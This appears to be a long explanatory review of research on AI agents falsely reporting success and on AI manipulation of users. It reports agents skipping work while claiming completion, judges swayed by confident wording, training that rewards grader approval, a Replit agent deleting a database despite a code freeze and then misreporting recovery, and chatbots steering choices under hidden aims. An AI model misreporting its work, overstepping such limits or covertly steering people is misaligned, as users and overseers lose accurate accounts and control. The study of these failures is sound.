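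Some evidence does point towards deliberate deceit. During a test in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. The agents expected a scorer to inspect their records. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls. In the paper's own experiment, agents had nothing to hide and no reason to mislead anyone.

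### Reviews that skipped files

Smyth and colleagues built a test called OverclaimBench from five review jobs, including a security audit of a billing service, a decision on whether to release a payments program, and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. Each model could process all the files for a job at once, so an agent had no technical reason to skip any. The instructions also asked the agent to state the scope of its review.

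The researchers ran twelve models, among them Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6, 20 times on each job. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three jobs, which left 1,140 runs. They counted a file as opened if the agent's tool calls returned even one line found only in that file. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs.

Another language model then compared each report with the list of opened and unopened files. For 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, the report included an explicit claim to have covered everything, and for 27.5%, it didn't mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading. Together they account for 80.4% of the incomplete reviews (the parts add up to slightly less because of rounding). For the remaining 19.6%, the report disclosed that the review was incomplete.

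The mix of false claims and omissions varied by model. Grok 4.6 falsely claimed full coverage in only 10% of its incomplete reviews but left the gap unmentioned in 66%, so a test that counted only false statements would have made its reports look far more dependable than they were. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for the Luna version of GPT-5.6, and more capable models within a family did no better.

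The researchers had planted between one and four defects in each set of files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed 77%, but anyone who read their reports would have known that defects might remain.

In another 1,200 runs, the researchers either required or forbade agents to hand parts of the job to other agents. Sharing the work increased the number of complete reviews. When agents still left files unopened, 83% to 100% of their reports were misleading, depending on the model.

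OverclaimBench misses some overclaims. An agent that read one line of a long file and claimed to have studied all of it would pass. In nearly 18% of the runs that counted as complete, the agent had read less than half of the lines. But the researchers made the jobs demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming, and they refined them mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. The percentages therefore describe long and tedious reviews, and an agent asked to cancel one subscription has much less work to skip.

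### Failed tasks with a confident ending

OverclaimBench compares agents' reports with what the agents did. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, instead compared reports with the final state of the system, using public recordings of agents from eight model families in simulated customer service. After each task, a program had checked whether that state matched what a correct performance would have produced. Advani searched the closing message of every failed task for phrases that claim success, such as "all set", and for phrases that admit failure or pass the customer to a human.

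| Setting | Tasks | Failures | Failures reported as success | Failures admitted | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

False successes may have been so rare in the telecom tasks because the simulated customer could check the state of things independently. But no other setting allowed this, so some other feature of the telecom tasks could be responsible.

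The share of failures that models reported as successes also varied widely, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. When Qwen3-Max-Thinking falsely reported success, its reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked, but no check of whether it had.

Advani repeated the analysis with older models that operated simulated personal apps and recorded their own verdict, "success" or "fail", in a database. The models recorded "success" in 75.8% of the failed runs that had a verdict. This figure excludes two agent designs that always recorded "success".

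Advani's count would miss an agent that skipped half its checks but left the database in the right state by luck, because that task did not fail. The phrase search is also crude, since it could match a message that truthfully reports one finished step of a task that failed elsewhere. Manual labels for 200 messages agreed with the automatic ones 91.5% of the time, so such errors were probably uncommon.

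Companies often have another language model, called a judge, read an agent's transcript and decide whether the task succeeded. Advani tried five judges with several sets of instructions. None exceeded an AUC of 0.65 (chance is 0.5) at telling false successes from real ones. Giving them the full task specification did not help.

The judges seemed to rely on wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored transcripts with assertive phrases as 0.27 to 0.36 more complete than transcripts with admissions of failure, regardless of the outcome. When one failed task ended in a false claim of success and another in an honest admission, the judges rated the false one as more likely to have failed only 18% to 30% of the time. The judge that scored best never saw the closing message. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Their mistake resembles that of people who take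 a speaker's confident tone as a sign of accuracy.

AI agents can also accept false success messages. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) altered copies of familiar kinds of website in ways a competent user could notice and work around. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return on a shopping site, received a forged confirmation, and finished without opening the order to check whether the return was there. It completed the same task on the unaltered site. Of all the runs with forged confirmations, 70% failed.

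On the altered websites, between 54% and 85% of the runs that six agents declared finished had failed, depending on the agent. Not all of these were false claims of success, because an agent could declare a run finished without claiming it had succeeded. Ordinary websites would produce fewer such failures. The alterations lowered people's first-attempt success rate by 10 percentage points on the 140 tasks they attempted, and the agents' average success rate by 23 points across all 519 tasks.

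### Reports from real programming work

Yang and colleagues took their reports from programmers' ordinary work on public software projects. They checked 435 reports against the agent's record up to that point and found that 162 (37.24%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Of these, 62 contained one such claim, 43 contained two, and 57 three or more.

This count is broader than Advani's or Smyth and colleagues' because it includes reports of successful tasks that gave a wrong number or an unfounded explanation of a fault. A missing test alone was not enough for a report to be counted. The researchers also kept reports in the total when they could not determine whether some of the claims were true, so the true share could be higher.

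A further analysis sorted a separate set of 339 claims by type of error. Users had challenged these claims, and agents had then admitted they were wrong or corrected them. In 69%, the agent had overstated what the work achieved. For example, one agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it belonged to. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally. It hung when the user tried it. Another agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line reporting 236 files checked and no fixes applied, then told the user "All clean." A later check found an error.

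These cases come from users who noticed something, so the mix may differ among claims that nobody questioned. Resolving a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded response and execution time. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.6 minutes, because a few cases took much longer than the rest.

The headline percentages from these studies are not comparable. Smyth and colleagues' 80.4% is a share of incomplete reviews, Advani's 47% is a share of failed retail tasks, and Yang and colleagues' 37% is a share of all reports. In OverclaimBench, 55% of all runs produced misleading reports.

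### The chance that "Done" is false

A user who reads "Done" doesn't know whether the task failed, so the share of failures that agents report as success does not answer their question. They need the share of success reports that are false. If the agent reports every real success, this is

(failure rate × share of failures reported as success) ÷ (success rate + failure rate × share of failures reported as success).

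If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and reports 47% of its failures as successes, about 5% of its success reports are false (0.047 ÷ 0.947). If it succeeds 70% of the time, about 17% are false (0.141 ÷ 0.841). The table also includes the lowest and highest shares of failures reported as successes that Advani found among models in customer service.

| Success rate | 13% of failures reported as success | 47% | 79% |
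|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5.3% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| 90% | 1.4% | 5.0% | 8.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

An agent that fails 30% of the time but reports most of its failures gives success reports about as reliable as those of an agent that fails 10% of the time and reports about half. "Done" is strong evidence of success from the first agent, but from the second it only lowers the risk of failure from 10% to about 5%.

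Whether 5% is low enough depends on the task. Suppose checking the account page takes a dollar's worth of time and would reveal 80% of failed cancellations. Under the cost-of-checking rule, checking is worthwhile at 5% if a false "Done" would cost more than about $25. At 17%, the threshold is about $7. An unwanted subscription at $12 a month would exceed the $25 threshold in its third month.

The share of failures reported as success can also change with task difficulty. In the simulated personal apps, it was 88% for the easiest tasks and 70% for the hardest. Easy tasks presumably fail less often, so "Done" may still be more reliable after one. But users can't assume that an agent will notice when it fails an easy task.

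Some agents also fail to report some of their successes. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) told agents to end each message to a simulated customer with a label for the stage the task had reached. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra (once the researchers ignored a formatting fault) labelled finished tasks correctly only 48% to 64% of the time. When they mislabelled a finished task, they always named an earlier stage. If an agent succeeded at 90% of its tasks but reported only half of those successes, and also reported 47% of its failures as successes, 9.5% of its success reports would be false. An agent that is cautious about reporting success on finished tasks may also be cautious on failed ones, which would lower the figure.

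In a separate test with scripted tasks, Wang and colleagues took away a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The share of tasks labelled complete rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the tasks were just as unfinished as before. Perhaps the agents were labelling their own part of the job as complete, but a user who saw only the label would probably assume the whole job was complete.

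### Training for apparent success

A model can write that it opened 80 files as easily as it can write that it opened 11, but actually opening the other 69 takes many more steps. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may favour reporting the work over doing it.

Training on graders' approval can reward false reports as well as convincing wrong answers. Suppose an agent reads 50 of 80 files in each of two attempts, but reports reading 50 in one and all 80 in the other. A grader who sees only the reports will probably prefer the second, and training will then make false reports more common. Many training methods also give a single score to a whole attempt, so a false sentence in an otherwise good attempt is reinforced along with the good work.

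An agent could also learn to overclaim even if no grader rewarded a false report. If every training task is short enough for the agent to finish, "do the work and report it as done" and "report the work as done" always earn the same score, and the model may learn either. The difference appears only on a task long enough for the agent to stop early. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a similar case in a video game, where a program rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

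*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether training teaches models to pursue the grader's approval. This is hard to observe because a model that seeks approval and a model that tries to do the task behave identically whenever the grader rewards good work. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. They trained each version further on invented documents in which the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted another. Then they counted how often each version did what the grader wanted and how often it did what the users or developers wanted.

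Later versions did what the grader wanted more often, including, as Smyth and colleagues note, when the grader preferred completing the task to being honest. The experiment covered one training run and does not show that the training caused any particular false "Done". It does show that training for ability alone can push a model towards whatever it has learned that graders reward. This makes Smyth and colleagues' first explanation more plausible, though they did not test either explanation themselves.

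OpenAI has given a similar account of its own models. In 2025 it acknowledged that its coding agent Codex sometimes falsely claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks, as Nolan reports. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed false claims by o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and then trained models on impossible tasks, rewarding them for admitting failure. Still, 93.6% of the later GPT-5.6 models' reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. The training may have lowered that figure, but a model that learns to admit that a task is impossible may not learn to admit that it skipped a tedious part.

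Cost may explain why agents leave work unfinished. Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that human graders tended to prefer long answers, which are expensive, so developers pushed models to be concise. If they push too far, Singhal said, models start to do less than the user asked. That would explain why the 69 files went unopened, but not the claim to have read them.

### What users catch

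Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether people notice flawed work that looks successful. They asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's program was correct in two tasks. It had an obvious defect in two others, which made an automatic check fail and display a comment about the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that the check did not catch. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions. They could read and change the code, run it with their own examples, and question the agent before submitting the program.

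Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one (79%), they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first half of the experiment, they were nearly as confident about the programs they had failed to fix (4.12 on average) as about the ones they had fixed (4.30).

In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than the compulsory check, but often the extra checks could not have exposed the defect. One program, which was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

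In 23 cases, people did only general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to look over its own work. In 35 cases, they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, but in five of these they did not realize what it meant. They recognized the defect in the other 30 and fixed it in 26 of them. The only other two fixes came from elsewhere, one from a general check and one from reading the code.

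People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Those who rated themselves as advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. A user can therefore give an agent work that they lack the skill to check, and feel as confident about the result as someone who has that skill.

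Seeing a failure seemed to help people fix silent defects only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the task came immediately after one with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct program came in between. People may have discounted the earlier failure after a single success.

That interpretation is uncertain because the 11 cases came from only six people. It also doesn't fit the rest of the data very well. People fixed about 39% of silent defects when no visible failure had occurred earlier in the round. If a failure made them more careful for a while and the effect then wore off, their success rate should have returned to about 39%, but it dropped to 9%. The defects also varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. Adjusting for difficulty didn't remove the difference between the two sequences, but with so few people, chance could have exaggerated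 it.

After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their programs had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They did not check more often, but they were more likely to recognize the defect when they did. Practice with the tasks may explain part of the improvement. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes, so people might check more carefully at work. But these participants could see the whole program, while the user with the subscription sees only the word "Done."

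Experienced users seem to expect the worst failures to be hard to see. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Microsoft, used 163,487 Reddit posts to identify 23 ways agents fail the people who delegate work to them. In 10.3% of the 6,623 failures it found, the agent reported an action that it had never taken or had taken differently. In another kind of failure, a company scored a customer-service agent on how quickly it resolved requests, and the agent began marking them as resolved before customers confirmed that anything was fixed.

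The researchers then had 73 regular users of agents read and rate short scenarios. Types of failure that people rated as more severe tended to be rated as harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 types). False reports of actions were among the types rated both severe and hard to notice.

These ratings are opinions about written scenarios, and nobody measured which failures participants would have noticed. People may also consider a failure worse because it is hidden. Participants who had experienced a type of failure rated it as less severe and easier to notice than those who had not, and they were more willing to delegate again. But people can report only the failures they discovered. If an agent falsely reports that five tasks are finished and the user catches one, the user knows only about that one and may think such failures are easier to notice than they are.

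### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software with an agent from Replit. The agent deleted the live database even though Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. According to SFist (2025), Lemkin said that the agent also fabricated reports and user data, and that it claimed recovery was impossible.

Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin a rollback, which restores an earlier version of a database, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data anyway and concluded that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the available options. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced new safeguards, including automatic separation of development and live databases.

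News reports described a cover-up, and the agent wrote a kind of confession, saying it had "panicked". The confession is no better as evidence than its claim about the rollback, because the same model generated both. It does not establish that the agent meant to deceive Lemkin, or why it deleted the database.

The false claim about the rollback was unusual because it made the damage look permanent. Most of the false reports that researchers have counted make an agent's work look better than it was. If Lemkin had believed the agent, the data would have stayed lost even though there was a working way to restore it.

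## When misplaced trust is used to manipulate

Nobody seems to have gained from the Replit agent's false claim that a rollback would not work. But an AI's false or slanted statement can serve somebody's purpose. A household assistant might write "nothing else is affected" because it has overlooked something or because its maker earns money when the user approves, and the user sees the same words either way.

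### What counts as manipulation

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tests its models for manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by its researchers Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion is open about its goal and offers relevant facts and sound reasons, so it succeeds only if those reasons hold up when the person examines them. Deception, or deliberately causing a false belief, is a form of manipulation. Manipulation can also use true statements, as when an assistant frightens a user who worries about money by telling real stories of families ruined by small debts. An honest error is not manipulation because it is not an attempt to influence the person, though it can mislead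 them just as badly.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish the harm in the process of manipulation from the harm in its outcome. An attempt to bypass someone's reasoning wrongs them even if it fails or the resulting choice turns out well. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is narrower and prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) instead defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective the user cannot see. The two definitions usually cover the same cases, but a person can manipulate openly, for instance by making a friend feel guilty about a favour they both know is at issue. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts secrecy as a useful sign of manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

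### Three versions of one request

Suppose the assistant writes, "I will cancel the duplicate subscription; nothing else is affected. Approve?" The user's mother watches films on the second account, so the request is misleading in each of the following cases.

In the first case, the agent is mistaken. It found two payments to the same provider and no sign of a second viewer. The error is honest because the agent did not choose its words for their effect on the user.

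In the second, the assistant's maker profits from the approval, perhaps because a rival film service pays it for each customer who leaves. If the maker has told the model to leave out facts that make users hesitate, such as a second profile on the account, the maker is manipulating the user through the model. An accurate request that mentioned the payment would be rational persuasion, even though the maker profits. If the request were accurate but hid the payment, it would count as manipulation under Smith and colleagues' definition. It arguably would under Akbulut and colleagues' definition too, since the user would have read the request more sceptically had they known about the payment.

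In the third case, the model pursues an aim of its own. For example, training might have left it with a tendency to gain access to accounts, and approving the cancellation would also let it keep the user's payment details. If the model words the request to hide this, it is the manipulator, even if its maker doesn't know. This example is hypothetical. In the hidden-aim experiments described below, the researchers gave the models their aims.

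A researcher with access to the model could try to tell these cases apart by changing what makes users refuse. If mentioning a second profile no longer made users refuse, a mistaken agent would write the same request as before, but an agent that had been hiding the profile to win approval would have no reason to leave it out. A user who sees only one message cannot run this test.

### Whether manipulation needs intent

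Some systems don't fit neatly into any of these cases. Suppose the developer trained the assistant on users' approvals, but nobody told it to hide anything and it doesn't plan to. Users approved requests less often when they mentioned complications, so training made such requests rarer. The assistant now leaves out second profiles out of habit.

The argument for calling this omission manipulation is that training, which can make wrong outputs more convincing, favoured it because it stopped users from thinking of a reason to refuse. The omission also does to the user what a scheming salesperson's omission would do. If manipulation is wrong because of what it does to a person's reasoning, it is wrong even when nobody is scheming.

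*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) explains when training gives a system an incentive to manipulate people. A system's reward often depends on what people do, so if it can easily influence them, changing their behaviour will often increase its reward. A system whose outputs barely affect people has little to gain from trying. The paper treats incentives as one of four aspects of manipulation, alongside intent, covertness and harm.

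Critics can reply that this stretches the word "manipulation". Voters may favour candidates with deep voices, making such voices common in parliament, but a politician born with one has not manipulated anybody. Selection explains why the trait is common, but does not make it an attempt to influence. Calling something manipulation is also an accusation, so there must be someone to accuse. And if every persuasive habit a model acquired in training counted as manipulation, so would its politeness and good grammar.

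The last point is the weakest, because an assistant can be polite without withholding a fact that matters to the user's decision. The others are stronger, but they depend on what intent requires. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* cites a definition under which a system has intent, even without a humanlike mind, if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This includes a model that works out which facts to omit and excludes influence that happens by chance. The assistant with the habit falls in between, since its omissions are systematic but unplanned.

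The philosopher Michael Klenk offers another way to deal with that case. He argues that manipulation is always careless, meaning that manipulators don't care whether their influence gives people good reasons. Training that rewards approval however the model wins it is careless in this sense, and the carelessness is the developer's. When a model has no plan, it seems better to blame the developer, especially once the developer knows what the training rewards, though the user still loses the account whether or not we call this manipulation.

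### Experiments with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people three hypothetical decisions each. Some people chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to handle emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, for example a suspiciously cheap product with almost no reviews. People rated the options, talked to an assistant based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

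A neutral assistant tried to help the user. A second assistant secretly tried to move the user towards a harmful option. A third had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics, such as flattery, false urgency and guilt.

| Decision | Assistant | Moved to a harmful option | Moved to the good option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% |
| Purchases | Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% |
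| Purchases | Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems | Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Emotional problems | Hidden aim | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Emotional problems | Hidden aim and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The differences in harmful moves between the neutral assistant and the other two are fairly large (Cohen's *h* of 0.64 to 0.68, where 0.5 is conventionally medium and 0.8 large). But the choices had no real consequences, and every participant had an assistant, so the figures combine the harm from a manipulative assistant with the loss of a helpful one.

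Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim is enough to do harm, because giving the assistant a list of tactics added almost nothing. But the assistant without the list also knew each user's personality traits, had instructions to consider the weaknesses that went with them, and was promised 100 points for the targeted option and 50 for any other harmful one. Most people found this assistant helpful, including 87% of those making purchases. Only 13% of those making purchases mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when asked for their general impressions.

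Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested the case in which a company profits from the manipulation. They asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495, and secretly chose a random fifth of the books people saw to be sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page, and others a chatbot based on one of five leading models. In the table, detection accuracy is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.

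| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot argued for them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot argued for them and hid its purpose | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Chatting by itself made little difference, as the first two rows do not differ significantly. The instruction to persuade made the difference, and all five models followed it about equally well. People chose sponsored books most often in conversations where the chatbot described the other books flatly and with caveats. The warning and labels did not significantly reduce sponsored choices, although this compares two experiments run a few weeks apart.

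Afterwards, people could swap their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the five groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of real conviction. It may also mean that the steering did people little harm, since the researchers had chosen the sponsored books at random and had no reason to expect them to be worse. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a chatbot can steer people's choices without their noticing than that the steering leaves them worse off.

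More specific warnings may work better than labels. Smith and colleagues had 488 people seek advice from an agent with a harmful hidden aim. About half saw on-screen warnings during the conversation that named the agent's tactics and possible motives, and their beliefs moved 78% less towards the agent's aim than the others' did. The experiment had no honest agent for comparison, so it doesn't measure how much the manipulative agent itself changed beliefs. The warnings were also based on the agent's own plan, which a real manipulator would not reveal. When two of the researchers tried to identify tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and a language model hardly agreed with them at all.

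### Google DeepMind's evaluation

Akbulut and colleagues ran a much larger test of Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their opinion on a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements. Some then talked to the model, which had a covert goal of moving them towards one side. The researchers told it to use manipulative tactics in one version, and in another gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

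The table shows how many people switched to the side the AI or the cards favoured, among those who had started on the other side. It also shows how many in each group gave up or staked part of a bonus payment. The percentages are calculated from the published counts and odds ratios.

| Outcome | Cards | AI with a goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
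| Switched preferred investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Switched preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Donated to a policy campaign | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Staked money on the investment | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Paid for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had a large effect on opinions about investments, but its effects on donations and supplement trials were not statistically significant. When given only a goal, the model did worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preference for a supplement (50% versus 58%). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards on health topics made it dull and repetitive, and that the cards, presented as reviews from focus groups, were unusually persuasive.

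Since the cards were also one-sided, these comparisons measure what a conversation adds to a slanted text. They do not show how far people ended up from the views they would have formed with balanced information. Some people may also have changed their minds for good reasons, and Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it cannot distinguish those changes from manipulation.

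In the evaluation's policy conversations, a second language model checked the first model's replies for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the first model was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when the first model was given only a goal. This suggests that a goal can lead to some manipulation even without instructions to manipulate, although the second model often misjudged a set of difficult examples. Using more tactics did not reliably make the first model more successful, and people were less likely to move towards its side in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt.

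### Eight weeks of covert steering

Participants in these experiments had come to discuss the subject on which the AI was set up to influence them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested AI persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search and other common features, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some people's chatbot argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others had an unmodified chatbot.

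The covert arguments moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.069. At the end, some people from the unmodified group had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income. It moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. If the question had been on a ballot, the covert campaign would have shifted about 1% of votes and the single conversation about 21%.

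One reason is that basic income rarely came up. Even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy, 40% of the covert group never saw it mentioned. But people who did receive a covert argument moved by only an estimated 0.068. The passages naming basic income typically totaled 54 words per conversation in the covert group, compared with 212 in the open group. The covert group also found the chatbot slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

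These results are reassuring about political opinions, but less so about agents. An agent that manages subscriptions can bring up a cancellation at any time, whereas a chatbot has to wait for the user to mention the economy. The agent can also succeed by getting one click, without changing the user's mind for long.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

An agent can also encounter manipulation by others. Many websites use dark patterns, designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a box already ticked to share their data. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern. Twenty-two people did half the tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's agent Operator doing the other half. They could let a recording continue, which counted as approval, or skip the task.

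Across the 16 tasks, people avoided the dark pattern an average of 72% of the time on their own and 85% when they supervised. Avoidance rose in ten tasks, stayed the same in four and fell in two. The figures for individual tasks are rough because each condition had only about eleven people per task.

Much of the improvement may have come from the agent. The researchers chose Operator because it was the most cautious of the six agents they tested. Working alone, it had avoided 11 of the dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. The table shows how people did on those five.

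| Dark pattern | People alone | People supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Box already ticked | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose personal data | 25% | 50% |
| Unnecessary registration | 40% | 25% |
| Important information disguised | 20% | 33% |

Supervisors avoided these five patterns 54% of the time on average, compared with 98% for the other eleven. They did worst where the agent had left the decision to the user.

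Supervision also narrowed people's attention. They looked mainly at what the agent had selected, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." They reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did themselves. Thirteen of the 22 participants said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Supervisors often avoided a dark pattern without recognizing it, because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. This does not protect people from a manipulative request that looks routine.

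### From overreliance to manipulation

People who worry about manipulation by agents often imagine a gradual process in which the assistant handles invitations and reminders well for months, the user stops checking, and then a harmful request gets through. The assistant's good record can cause this only if trust earned on harmless tasks carries over to the harmful one.

Most of these experiments don't test whether misplaced trust makes people easier to manipulate. In the studies by Sabour, Smith, Salvi, Akbulut and their colleagues, participants met the AI for the first time and faced its influence in the same session. These studies show that an AI can steer people without earning their trust first. Salvi and colleagues note that repeated use could strengthen the effect or make people more sceptical. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted AI more made slightly more harmful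 purchases, but the relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.09) and was absent for emotional problems.

Velez and colleagues came closer, because their participants had used the chatbot for a month before the steering began. Average trust in it rose over that month from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. People who trusted it before the steering moved by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.38). Everyone had the same first month, so the experiment can't show what that month added. In a separate experiment, people new to the chatbot moved by 0.56 or 0.82 standard deviations after one open conversation, depending on the model, more than the 0.36 among regular users. The two samples differed, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that familiarity makes people easier to persuade.

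A direct test would randomly give some people weeks of good help and others either no help or help with visible errors, then have the agent make the same harmful request to everyone. Salem and colleagues' robot experiment used a small version of this design, and people followed the robot's odd requests about as often whether or not it had just malfunctioned.

People may approve a harmful request even if the assistant hasn't built up a good record and the request isn't cleverly worded. In Yan's simulation, people who decided on every action approved 40% of the actions that overreached, although the requests described those actions accurately and the assistant was new to them. Outsiders can also exploit approval requests.

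Even if trust carries over between tasks, a good record on harmless ones is poor evidence about hidden aims. Suppose a user thinks there is a 1% chance that the assistant's maker has given it a secret reason to push certain cancellations. If the assistant then drafts 200 invitations correctly, the chance is still 1% by Bayes' rule, because an assistant with the secret reason would have drafted them just as well. To learn whether it is honest about cancellations, the user would have to compare some of its past cancellation requests with the provider's account pages.

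## What reduces misplaced trust, and at what cost

A remedy for misplaced trust should lead people to accept fewer wrong outputs. An alarming enough warning will always do that, because it makes people accept fewer outputs of every kind. A useful test therefore also measures how many correct outputs people reject because of the remedy, and how much time or effort the remedy takes.

As AI improves, rejecting right answers becomes a bigger problem. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, and a warning lowers acceptance of both right and wrong answers by 10 percentage points. Over 100 answers, people will on average accept 0.5 fewer wrong answers and reject 9.5 more right answers. The warning is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 19 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

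### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think about a decision before they can continue. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, describe a well-known test by Buçinca and colleagues (2021). People looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a similar-tasting replacement with less. A simulated AI advised them and was right for three quarters of the meals. Some of the time, people saw its advice and explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, they had to decide before they saw the advice, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

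When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice immediately followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. With a forcing design, people followed the wrong advice 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time. People without AI found it 49% of the time on the same meals, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

Across all the meals, forcing made almost no difference (57% right, compared with 56%). By a rough calculation from these averages, people did about 5 points worse with a forcing design when the AI was right. They also found the system more complex with forcing. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that participants disliked the forcing designs, and that the people who gained most were those already inclined to reason things through. It also quotes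 a researcher who says consumers usually abandon systems that demand mental effort, no matter how much the systems would improve their decisions.

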